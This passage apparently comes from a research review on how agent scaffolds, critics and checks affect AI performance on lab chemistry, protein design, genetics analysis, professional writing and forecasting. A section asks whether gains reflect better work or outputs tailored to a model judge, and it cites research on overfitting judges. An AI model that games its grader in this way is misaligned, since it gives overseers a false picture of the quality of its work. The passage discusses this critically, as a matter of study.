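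GPT-5 recorded the problem in its laboratory notebook, and the staff changed several stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately. The typical spread fell to 17%, which cut the chance of preferring the worse mixture to about 20%. Achieving the same precision with replicates alone would have taken 22 wells per mixture, so a plate would have held 14 mixtures instead of 78. Noise therefore reduces the number of mixtures each round can test as well as the reliability of the results.

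Noise also produces false accepts. The highest of several thousand readings tends to come from a good mixture whose reading was also raised by chance, so Smith and colleagues retested the leading mixtures in larger vessels. Even a real experiment can be a poor guide if its conditions differ from those that matter. A mixture's output, for example, depends on its oxygen supply, which differs between a small well and a test tube. Of the six best mixtures, the one with the lowest cost in tubes produced the least protein in 384-well plates, and the one that produced the most in plates came fifth in tubes. Six mixtures are too few to show a trend, and the plate readings for some of them varied widely.

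### A reaction improved in two rounds

A medicinal chemistry project got a useful result from even fewer rounds. OpenAI and Molecule.one connected GPT-5.4 to an automated laboratory and asked it to improve a reaction that chemists use to build drug-like molecules. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the system found an additive that raised yields for over 80% of the starting materials tested. AI Brief's *OpenAI says GPT-5.4 helped improve a medicinal chemistry reaction* (2026) reports two experimental cycles and a rise in mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. The project ran 10,080 reactions over three months, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 powers AI chemist in robotic lab, boosting reaction yields*.

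R&D World reported that human chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand, with and without the additive. This was a controlled test of the additive, but it does not measure the scaffold gain, because GPT-5.4 might have proposed the same additive from its training, without any laboratory results. To find out, researchers could ask the model for its best suggestions before the experiments and test those alongside the system's final choice.

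### Designing proteins in software and testing them once

In protein design, an agent can go through many rounds of design and scoring in software before anyone makes a molecule. The usual task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview a list of targets, a budget for cloud computing and a 16,000-word protocol. Claude chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and scored the results with structure predictors, models that estimate how two proteins fit together. It usually revised the best candidates and scored them again. After 24 to 48 hours, it delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

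Two contract laboratories then made and tested the designs. Claude received none of their results, so the predictors served as the check and the laboratories as the grader. On the 15 targets with usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and 14 targets had at least one binder. The grader was imperfect too, since the two laboratories agreed on only 89% of the designs that both measured.

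Every campaign used the full protocol, so there is no score for Claude without it. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matched campaign by human experts either. The rankings give some idea of what the computed check contributed. Across 41 ranked lists, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs on those lists. This 21-point gap probably understates the value of the predictors, because they had already screened everything on the lists. Claude's ranking was largely based on the predictors' score and was no better at picking out binders, so the model's own judgment seems to have added little at that stage.

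Mythos Preview also produced more binders when it had a larger computing budget. When it worked on 14 targets at once, 104 of its 390 designs bound to their targets, counting only the 13 targets with usable results. When it worked on the same targets one at a time, with 2.8 times the computing budget for each, 143 of 390 bound. The improvement may have come from the larger budget or from working on a single target.

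The results also show why a wide laboratory round finds less than the independent-wells calculation suggests. Among the top five designs on each list, 44% bound. If designs succeeded independently at that rate, testing five would find at least one binder 94% of the time, but it did so for only 27 of the 41 lists (66%). Outcomes are correlated because most designs for a hard target fail, and because designs for the same target tend to be variants of one another. For TNFα, a difficult target, all 12 binders came from four of the 92 protein shapes that Claude had tried.

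OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a different approach. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of binders by reasoning and writing code, without calling a specialized design model. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, with at least one binder for each of five targets.

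In another experiment, the GPT-6 models redesigned the sequences of existing proteins. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six nanobodies, a small type of antibody, 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are higher largely because the starting proteins already bound their targets.

凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, but the two figures come from separate experiments. Claude's 27% and GPT-6.2's 11% also come from separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure what a better scaffold adds. Measuring that gain would require one model to design binders with and without code and computed scores, and one laboratory to test equal numbers from each set.

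### How a search finds the predictor's mistakes

A structure predictor or simulator replaces a check that takes days with one that takes minutes, so a scaffold can run thousands of rounds instead of ten. But a longer search also gives the scaffold more chances to find candidates that score well because the predictor or simulator is wrong about them.

Suppose a predictor's score is the candidate's real quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The scaffold keeps the candidate with the highest score. On average, half of that candidate's lead in score over the average candidate is real quality and half is error. The table gives the leads in standard deviations of real quality. The last column adds a flaw that raises the score of one candidate in a thousand by 10 without improving its real quality.

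| Candidates scored | Lead by score | Real lead | Real lead with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

If the predictor makes only ordinary errors, a longer search still finds better candidates, though their scores increasingly overstate how good they are. If it has the flaw, scoring 10,000 candidates gives no better result than scoring 10, because the top-scoring candidate is almost certainly one of the few that exploit the flaw. A scaffold that revises its candidates towards higher scores may reach the flaw even sooner.

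On Claude's three least successful targets, only four of 210 designs bound, yet the median scores were 0.68 to 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound, was only slightly higher, at 0.72. Targets with higher scores tended to have more binders, but Claude could not have used the scores to decide which campaigns to abandon. More computed rounds would not have solved this problem, because the precision ceiling depends on how many of the designs that pass are right.

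One defense is to keep some predictors out of the search and use them only at the end. Shanehsazzadeh later rescored the designs with ten predictors and measured how well the scores ranked binders above non-binders, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The three predictors that had guided the campaigns reached 0.52, and the other seven reached 0.57. The designs had already been filtered with the first three, so their scores on those predictors varied less and were less informative. Held-out predictors can still make the same mistakes as those used in the search, as the language-model judges described earlier did.

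Computed benchmarks of protein design need the same caution. On MotifBench, which asks for proteins built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met both structural requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet confirmed that the designs work. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI called such evaluations "often of limited value", because a better computed score may not mean a more useful protein.

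### Analyses that run and give the wrong answer

Much of biology is done entirely on a computer, where an agent can run code as freely as a programmer can. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests agents on 103 such problems, mostly in genetics. In each, the agent must work out a particular quantity from messy data files. Li and Ho simulated the data so that every problem has one defensible answer, and a program grades the agent's answer. They estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem, while an attempt by a model costs less than a dollar. Each round of work is therefore cheap, but the agent can't consult the grader, and code that runs without errors may still perform an invalid analysis.

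In one problem, the agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest effect on LDL cholesterol, and how large that effect is, among 520 people invited to a study. The obvious approach is to take the laboratory measurements and test each variant against them. This runs without trouble and gives the wrong answer for three reasons:

- Some participants take statins, which lower their cholesterol, and the question is about untreated levels.
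- Only some of the invited people came to the laboratory, and those with high cholesterol were more likely to come.
- Two of the variants have faulty genetic data.

A correct analysis uses 100 participants with older, untreated measurements to estimate what everyone's LDL cholesterol would be without statins. It then gives more weight to the kinds of people who rarely attended, drops the two faulty variants, and runs the tests. The answer is variant 42, which raises LDL cholesterol by 9.96 mg/dL per copy. An agent that skips one of these steps gets a different but plausible number and no error message.

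GPT-5.5 solved 25.0% of the problems on average, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which ran in a separate setup, solved 33.2%. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the problems at least once, so a perfect check could have raised its score from 25% to 58% just by choosing among those attempts, which cost less than a dollar each. Newer models have appeared since, and *GeneBench-Pro* has expanded the benchmark to 129 harder problems.

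Li and Ho found that the models usually detected the warning signs in the data but failed to act on them. In an analysis of cancer mutations, GPT-5.4 tried removing some clusters that distort the result, found that this changed the estimate, and kept them in anyway. The problems have 3 to 13 points where a plausible wrong choice ruins the answer, with a median of six. If an agent made each choice correctly 80% of the time, it would solve 26% of problems with six such points and about 5% of those with 13.

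GeneBench shows how much reasoning can add when an agent has no reliable check on its conclusions. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9% with reasoning turned off and 25.0% at the highest reasoning setting. GeneBench does not include a model without tools, so it can't show how much the ability to run code added.

### Drug-discovery tasks and the value of a plan

Scale, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and Phylo, which makes AI tools for biomedical research, found similar failures in an evaluation of three coding agents. *Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?* (Akyürek, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested the agents on 66 computational tasks and gave them access to a few hundred biomedical functions. A language model graded the answers against criteria written by experts. On the 61 tasks that all three agents answered, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 62%, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro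 53%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 46%. Each model ran only in its own company's scaffold, so the scores combine the effects of model and scaffold.

Many of the wrong answers came from code that worked as written. Claude Code was asked for the electric charge of a drug molecule bound to a protein, and it reported 0 from the molecule's standard dictionary entry. That entry describes the free, neutral molecule. The bound one has a charge of −1, which the other two agents found by adding up the charges of its atoms in the structure file. In another task, all three agents had to find the gene with the most harmful variants linked to melanoma. They began with genes related to melanoma but then counted each gene's variants across all diseases, not just melanoma, so they named genes such as BRCA2 instead of CDKN2A.

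Simple checks could catch some of these errors. Codex once ran a prediction of how a liver enzyme would break down a zinc ion, and listed the ion in its final answer. A scaffold could easily reject a single metal atom listed as a drug. A check for the melanoma error would be harder to write in advance, because the count was correct and only its scope was wrong.

Choosing among the agents' answers would have helped here too. At least one of the three agents solved the task in 43 of 66 cases (65%), while Codex, the best of them, gave a nearly perfect answer in 27 of 61 (44%). "Solved" was a slightly looser standard than "nearly perfect", but most of the gap comes from the agents solving different tasks.

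Akyürek and colleagues also reran some of the tasks that all three agents had failed, this time giving them an expert's list of steps, databases and filters, but no answers. Most became solvable. Some might have succeeded on a second try anyway, and they do not report a rerun without the list. The list told the agents what to do but gave them no new way to check whether they had done it correctly. If most of the improvement came from the list, a scaffold can add a lot to this kind of work by supplying a good plan, even when nothing can verify the result.

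## Work that experts judge: model critics and rubrics in place of a mechanical check

Most of the drug-discovery tasks above had a definite answer, even when the agent couldn't confirm it. A legal memo or a market analysis has no single right version, so experts have to judge its quality. Scaffolds for this kind of work replace the mechanical check with a model critic, a rubric or a limited number of expert verdicts, and often combine them.

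### Critics, rubrics and expert labels

Suppose an agent has written ten drafts of a memo on whether a client can end a lease early. A model critic can score each draft or compare them in pairs. It needs only the task and the drafts, so it is easy to add to any scaffold. But if all ten drafts rely on a clause that a later amendment replaced, a critic that reads nothing else will probably miss the error. The critic is often the same model that wrote the drafts, and Hossain and colleagues found that even judge models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

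A rubric splits the judgment into smaller questions, such as whether the memo cites the amendment and whether it gives the right notice period. A model can answer these more reliably than it can tell whether a memo is good, but someone who knows about leases has to write the questions. OpenAI notes that rubrics are easy to read and adjust, but that developers calibrate them against only a small set of human preferences. *ARCANE* (2025) tries to match stakeholders' preferences more closely by training a manager agent to write the rubric through exchanges with them.

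The harm from an incomplete rubric depends on how the missing part relates to the rest. Suppose a memo's quality is the sum of its coverage, which the rubric measures perfectly, and its readability, which the rubric ignores, and both have the same spread. The best of ten drafts by coverage will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on that measure. If readability is unrelated to coverage, it stays at its average, and quality rises by the full 1.54. If drafts that cover more tend to read worse, with a correlation of −0.5, readability falls by 0.77 and half of the gain is lost. Revision is riskier than selection here, because the model can keep adding paragraphs until the memo covers every rubric item and is longer than any of the ten drafts.

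Expert labels can train the agent or measure a critic's errors, but a small number leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an expert identifies 50 bad memos, ten of which the critic accepted. The estimated false accept rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33%. If the model is right on 20% of attempts and the critic accepts 95% of the right ones, as in the earlier worked example, the precision ceiling could be anywhere from 42 to 68%. At half an hour per memo, labeling those 50 memos alone takes the expert 25 hours, and someone has to collect new labels when the model changes.

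### Finer scores from the same critic

Critics sometimes fail because their scores are too coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that an ordinary model judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and an ordinary judge uses only the most likely. LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the average instead:

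score = Σ *p*(*v*) × *v*,

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of score *v*. If a model puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a 5, the attempt gets 4.4. Another attempt with 90% on 4 and 10% on 5 gets 4.1. An ordinary judge would give both of them 4.

The scaffold repeats the scoring several times and averages the results. It scores three criteria separately: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. It then compares attempts in pairs and submits the overall winner. On pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, scoring on a single criterion ranked the successful one higher 75.2 to 76.4% of the time, depending on the criterion. Using all three raised this to 78.3%, a gain of only two to three points.

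In one Terminal-Bench task, agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One agent ran the original query on the real database for five minutes and compared the outputs. The other tested its version on a new database it had made, and failed. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the right attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. With finer scores on a 20-point scale, the same model chose the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin flip would have given about 56 right choices, so the probabilities behind the finer scores contained extra information.

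Tests determine success on two of the four benchmarks in the study. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best attempt would have scored 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and scored 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1% on their own and the best scored 76.8%, so the scaffold beat the best model by 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 issues.

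The third benchmark, MedAgentBench, has agents retrieve patient information and look up guidelines in a simulated record system. It is closer to the executable tasks than to those judged by expert opinion, because much of what the agent looks up is either right or wrong. Choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

RoboRewardBench, the fourth, tests the critic itself. The critic has to pick which of two videos of a robot attempting the same task shows more progress. Finer scores raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 87.4% with the same underlying model. Kwok and colleagues also applied the method to a model trained to score robot videos, and that model's average error against human labels fell from 1.11 to 0.72. A critic can evidently come closer to human verdicts, although how far a robot got is a more factual question than whether a memo is persuasive.

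### Checking claims against the source files

A critic that reads only the drafts can't tell if they all used the wrong document. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (October 2026) also gave the critic the source files and tools for searching them and recalculating figures. The system, VeriHarness, starts with ten drafts for a task. The critic is the same model that wrote them, and it never sees the rubric or the reference answers.

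In one example, the task is to give a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final one. All three give the currency as dollars. One copy of the model examines where the attempts differ and finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft. A second copy looks for errors the attempts share and finds from the source data that the currency should be euros. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it to 120 million euros, an answer none of the attempts had given.

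A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars. Zhang and colleagues found that votes often went wrong in this way in Claude Opus 4.8's work on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks. When the ten attempts at a task disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. When all ten agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time.

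The table gives each method's average gain over a single attempt, in points, across five benchmarks. Every method had the same ten attempts to work with, and one model both made and checked them.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Judge that scores all ten attempts at once | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Pairwise tournament | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | +2.3 | +1.6 |
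| Critic with access to the files | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | +4.4 | +4.1 |
| VeriHarness with revision | +6.2 | +6.4 |
| Selection by the grader itself | +15.5 | +13.5 |

Access to the files accounts for only about half of the gain from selection. The rest comes from the division of labor and from 18 short, human-written guides on how particular kinds of work go wrong. Following one guide, for example, the critic looks for provided documents that weren't opened in any attempt. Without the guides, the full system's average gain drops by about 2 points with either model. Revision also depends on the checks, since having the model write a new version from all ten attempts without consulting the files added only 2.7 points.

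Checking costs much less than producing the attempts. Selection cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and revision cost about three times as much as selection. The study's roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or about $40 for every ten.

### Five benchmarks and their graders

Only one of the five benchmarks has a purely mechanical grader. The table lists the gains from selection alone, then those from the full system.

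| Benchmark | Work | Grader | Flash | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | Gemini 3 Flash with an expert rubric | +5.2, +6.7 | +5.4, +11.7 |
| Workspace-Bench Lite | Documents based on many linked files | Claude Opus 4.8 agent with a rubric | +5.5, +8.9 | +4.5, +6.8 |
| WorkBuddy Bench | Code, office files and web pages | Tests and rules for code, rules and a model judge for office files, a judging pipeline for web pages | +4.6, +5.0 | +4.0, +4.7 |
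| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business spreadsheets | Program that recalculates the workbook and compares it with a reference | +4.2, +4.9 | +3.3, +4.2 |
| JobBench | Tasks from 35 white-collar occupations | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric | +2.6, +5.3 | +3.3, +4.8 |

The full system gained least on SpreadsheetBench 2, which is graded mechanically. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because the agent couldn't consult the grader. The ten attempts also differed less in quality there, so choosing the best one could add less. Selection achieved 42% of the possible gain on SpreadsheetBench 2 with Flash and 35% with Opus, compared with 13% and 19% on JobBench. This comparison is uncertain because a model grades JobBench, so the highest of ten grades is partly luck and the possible gain is probably smaller than it seems.

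Most of the gain from selection came from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On APEX-Agents with Opus, selection added 6.1 points where they disagreed and 0.6 where all ten gave the same answer. The copy of the model that looked for shared errors never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it missed many errors. In about 70% of the misses, it confirmed a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step, so a critic that uses the same model as the attempts seems to stop checking at the same point they did.

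Zhang and colleagues partly fixed this by letting the model write its own guides. They showed it the grader's verdicts on a set of development tasks, including cases where the model had confirmed a wrong answer, and tested the guides on other tasks. Starting with no guides, Opus gained 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2, more than it gained from human-written guides. Under one of the new guides, the critic must read the period in a growth rate's label and confirm that the formula uses the matching columns. Feedback on finished work can therefore improve the checks on later work, even when the agent never sees a verdict on its current task.

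### Learning a judge's preferences under a label budget

An agent may also be able to request verdicts while it works. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes a test in which an agent has to learn the preferences of a model judge with a hidden rubric. The agent writes a prompt, a second model uses it to produce samples, and the judge scores them. The agent then revises the prompt. Each score counts against a fixed budget of labels.

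In a June 2026 follow-up, the same team asked how much prompts and scaffolds could improve the results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 used them to write poems, and Opus 4.6 also simulated five judges with different tastes. The best combination roughly doubled the score at every label budget, from 100 to 10,000.

Much of the gain came from telling the agent that it could do better. One passage stated that a near-perfect prompt existed and that an average score of around 4 was far below what the agent could reach. At a budget of 1,000 labels, adding this passage alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's normalized scale. The agents learned more from each label without using more labels.

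With 10,000 labels, the agents usually stopped early, and pushing them to continue did not work well. One scaffold told the agent to work harder after every submission. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent eventually replied that it had run out of useful ideas, and these runs left more than half of the labels unused on average. Another scaffold did not let the run end until the agent had used 95% of its labels, so the agent used them to rescore prompts it had already tested.

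The two most effective scaffolds reduced the old material in the agent's context. One replaced the agent at each submission with a fresh copy, which received a summary and all the earlier results. The other regularly condensed the conversation. Both helped even at 1,000 labels, where the agents were using nearly the whole budget without them. With them, the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of labels, so they probably gained by analyzing each result more thoroughly. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager divided the budget among helper agents, did not help.

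These results complicate the thesis, because the judge was equally available with and without the improved scaffold. The gain came from making better use of a check the agent already had. The results are also weak evidence of what would happen with real experts. If an expert needed ten minutes for each label and charged $100 an hour, 1,000 labels would cost about $17,000, and no one could honestly promise the agent that a near-perfect score was possible. The judge's score was also the only measure of success, so the poems may have become better or only closer to what the judge scores highly.

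### Forecasts that can't be checked in time

A forecast has a definite answer, but the answer arrives weeks or months too late to help. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots predict things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Its own baseline bots all use the same standard prompt, and each searches the news, makes five forecasts and submits a combined one, so even the baseline is a simple scaffold.

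*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' results, compares the baseline with more elaborate bots that used the same model, GPT-5. In the fall 2025 tournament, the top five of these bots beat the baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Because the score is logarithmic, they put roughly 5 to 12% more probability on what happened, such as 63 to 67% instead of 60%. The synthesis equates this gain with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. That probably overstates what scaffolds add, because some of the top five's lead must be luck.

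Scaffolds also seem to have become more important, judging by the baseline's ranking. Its best bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The baseline dropped sharply in 2025 but then held steady relative to the size of the field, just outside the top tenth. Scaffolds were not the only difference between the bots, since the best baseline bot in spring ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

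Comparisons with a fixed model show smaller effects. In the spring, eleven baseline bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, including one with no research. The two best setups averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, with wide margins of error, and Metaculus concluded that no search provider was clearly better than another. More reasoning helped more consistently. The bot with more reasoning effort scored higher in all eight pairs that differed only in effort, and GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. As on GeneBench, the extra reasoning helped even though nothing could confirm the answer.

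Surveys of bot developers give some hints about which parts of a scaffold matter, such as using several research sources. But *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested 33 features on only about 42 bots and warns that many of the correlations may have other causes.

The outcome comes too late to improve the forecast, but a scaffold can use it on later questions, for example to correct a bot's habitual over- or underconfidence. If events that a bot rated 80% likely have happened 90% of the time, the scaffold can raise its future 80% forecasts to 90%. When Metaculus fitted such a correction to earlier forecasts, the bots' average squared error on yes-or-no questions fell by 0.016, a small but statistically reliable improvement.

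A track record can also help decide whose forecasts to combine. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters, while all 274 bots combined finished 12.08 points behind. The best bots had better models as well as better scaffolds, so the difference isn't purely a scaffold gain, but choosing those bots required known outcomes to rank them by.

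Forecasts can be graded against other forecasters' predictions before the outcomes are known. Metaculus optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 to match its human community's forecasts, and the prompt matched them better than the standard one did. On real outcomes in fall 2025, it did worse, averaging 2.8 points per question against 4.7. The difference could be chance, since such scores often have margins of error of about four points. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came 7th of Metaculus' 65 bots, so optimization doesn't always hurt. Forecasting is unusual because the outcomes eventually become known. If the fall prompt had been judged only against the community's forecasts, it would have counted as a success.

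### Better work or only better scores

The same doubt applies to every gain measured by a model judge. Critics may bring something like verifiability to fields that lacked it, or they may only bring the work closer to what a judge rewards. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, shows that the second possibility is realistic. The researchers used judges' scores to train a model that writes opening texts for another, unchanged model to raise that model's scores. They warn that developers can tune answers to overfit a judge's preferences.

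Some of VeriHarness's gain could come from tailoring work to its graders, although it wasn't designed to exploit them. Its guides for revising work include advice on how graders mark each type of document. On APEX-Agents with Opus, removing all the guides lowered the score from 47.5 to 42.0. Most of the guides concern real errors, so it is unclear how much of the 5.5 points came from presentation. Opus also started 12 points behind Flash on APEX-Agents, which is odd because it was ahead on the other four benchmarks. If Opus had the right content but presented it in a form that the grader marked down, revision could have raised its score without improving the content.

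The results show no sign that critics have an advantage when the grader is the same model. On Workspace-Bench Lite, which Opus graded, Flash gained more than Opus. On APEX-Agents, which a Gemini model graded, Opus gained more than Flash.

The best evidence of real improvement in that study comes from SpreadsheetBench 2. Because its grader compares cells with a reference workbook, a persuasive explanation can't raise the score. Scores still rose by 4 to 5 points, so the critic must have found real errors. But recalculating spreadsheet figures is easier than assessing a legal argument, which makes the result only indirect evidence about memos.

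The available human judgments support the more optimistic reading. Blinded raters preferred the VisualBench artifacts that a separate critic had reviewed, and finer-grained scoring brought a critic's judgments of robot videos closer to human labels. But much of what people judged in both cases was fairly factual. Human approval is also an imperfect standard. OpenAI reports that models trained on large sets of human preferences can learn to reward flattery and superficial features of style.

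Critics probably improve the parts of professional writing that can be checked against source files, such as figures, citations and missing items. No human expert graded VeriHarness's output, so it is unknown whether critics also improve the advice. Zhang and colleagues released their code and all of the attempts, which are part of what a test would need. Lawyers and bankers could compare the memos that VeriHarness selects with others from the same ten attempts, without knowing which ones it selected.

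## Comparing fields: does verifiability predict the gain?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that each cover one kind of work, with their own models, scaffold and baseline. A study of Lean proofs and a study of banking memos differ in so many ways that comparing their gains reveals little about the effect of verifiability. A fairer test is to run the same models in the same scaffold on tasks from several fields.

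McFadyen and colleagues come closest to this. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in the same ReAct loop on five benchmarks. The agent had a command line and Python on three of them: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It had no tools on the other two, Humanity's Last Exam and the hard part of HealthBench. In HealthBench, a model responds to conversations about health, and a judge model scores the response against criteria written by physicians.

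The scaffold was deliberately simple. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and when the conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced its older parts with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try something different. A judge model ended the run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model made five runs per task with oracle feedback and five without.

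The study measures how much a larger budget adds and how much further submissions add to the first. It doesn't measure the whole scaffold gain, because no run used a model without a scaffold.

### Gains from larger budgets

The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the one in the study. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

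| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

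Terminal-Bench shows almost no gain, but its budget grew by only 37%. The 9.2 is a rough extrapolation from that small increase, though all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, even though the study allowed 625 times as many tokens.

*More compute, more capability*, a post on the same research from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an explanation close to the thesis: more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. But the post also lists this as an open question, and two results in the table don't fit the explanation. Humanity's Last Exam gave the agent no tools and no way to check its work, yet the score rose by nearly 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent could run code but gained almost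 nothing, probably because 16 million tokens were already enough to get most of the benefit.

The result for Humanity's Last Exam includes runs with oracle feedback, which gained 15.5 points. Runs without feedback still gained 8.3 points. However, the researchers credited each run with its best submission, even when the agent had no way of knowing which one was best, so the 8.3-point gain includes the benefit of perfect selection. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their right answers.

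Task length may also explain some of the differences between fields. AISI found that when a task takes a skilled person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1). In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A reply to a patient is short, so it may need few tokens regardless of how easy it is to check. AISI measured the relationship between task length and tokens only in software and cybersecurity, where checks are good, so its data can't separate the effect of length from that of verifiability.

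### What oracle feedback added

The next table shows how much success rose from the first submission to the best one. The last column gives feedback's estimated effect on the log-odds of eventual success, from a regression that compares runs on the same task. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Effect in log-odds |
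|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | None | 9.3 | 25.2 | 0.79 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Command line, Python | 12.7 | 16.0 | 0.25 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | None | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.06 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | Command line, Python | 8.4 | 12.4 | 0.02 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | Command line, Python | 5.3 | 7.5 | −0.03 |

Only the effects on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were statistically significant. The largest benefit of a check appeared on Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert questions an agent can't normally check, and at first sight this fits the thesis poorly.

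But the experimenters supplied that check, so its effect shows how little the agent could check on its own. An agent answering exam questions without tools could check almost nothing. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the agent could already run programs and see the results, so being told "incorrect" added less. SWE-Bench Pro may fall in between because its hidden tests can require things that the project's own tests don't. On this reading, the result supports the claim that checks are valuable, but it doesn't show that expert knowledge is a verifiable field.

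Some of the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from educated guessing. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Feedback that an answer is wrong can lead the model to try others. It took 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain, mostly short answers in quick succession. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent agents from going through the options, but some of the remaining questions may have only a few plausible answers. Such guessing would be useless to a chemist who has to make and test every guess.

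HealthBench is harder to explain. Its agents also had no tools, and they saw how many points each response had earned, but this feedback hardly helped, possibly because it was poor. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. On HealthBench, its scores differed from those of two stronger judges by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where a perfect response scores 1. The agents also saw only a total, so they didn't know which of the physicians' criteria they had missed. Poor feedback would fit the thesis, in which accuracy matters, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the models didn't know enough medicine to write a better response.

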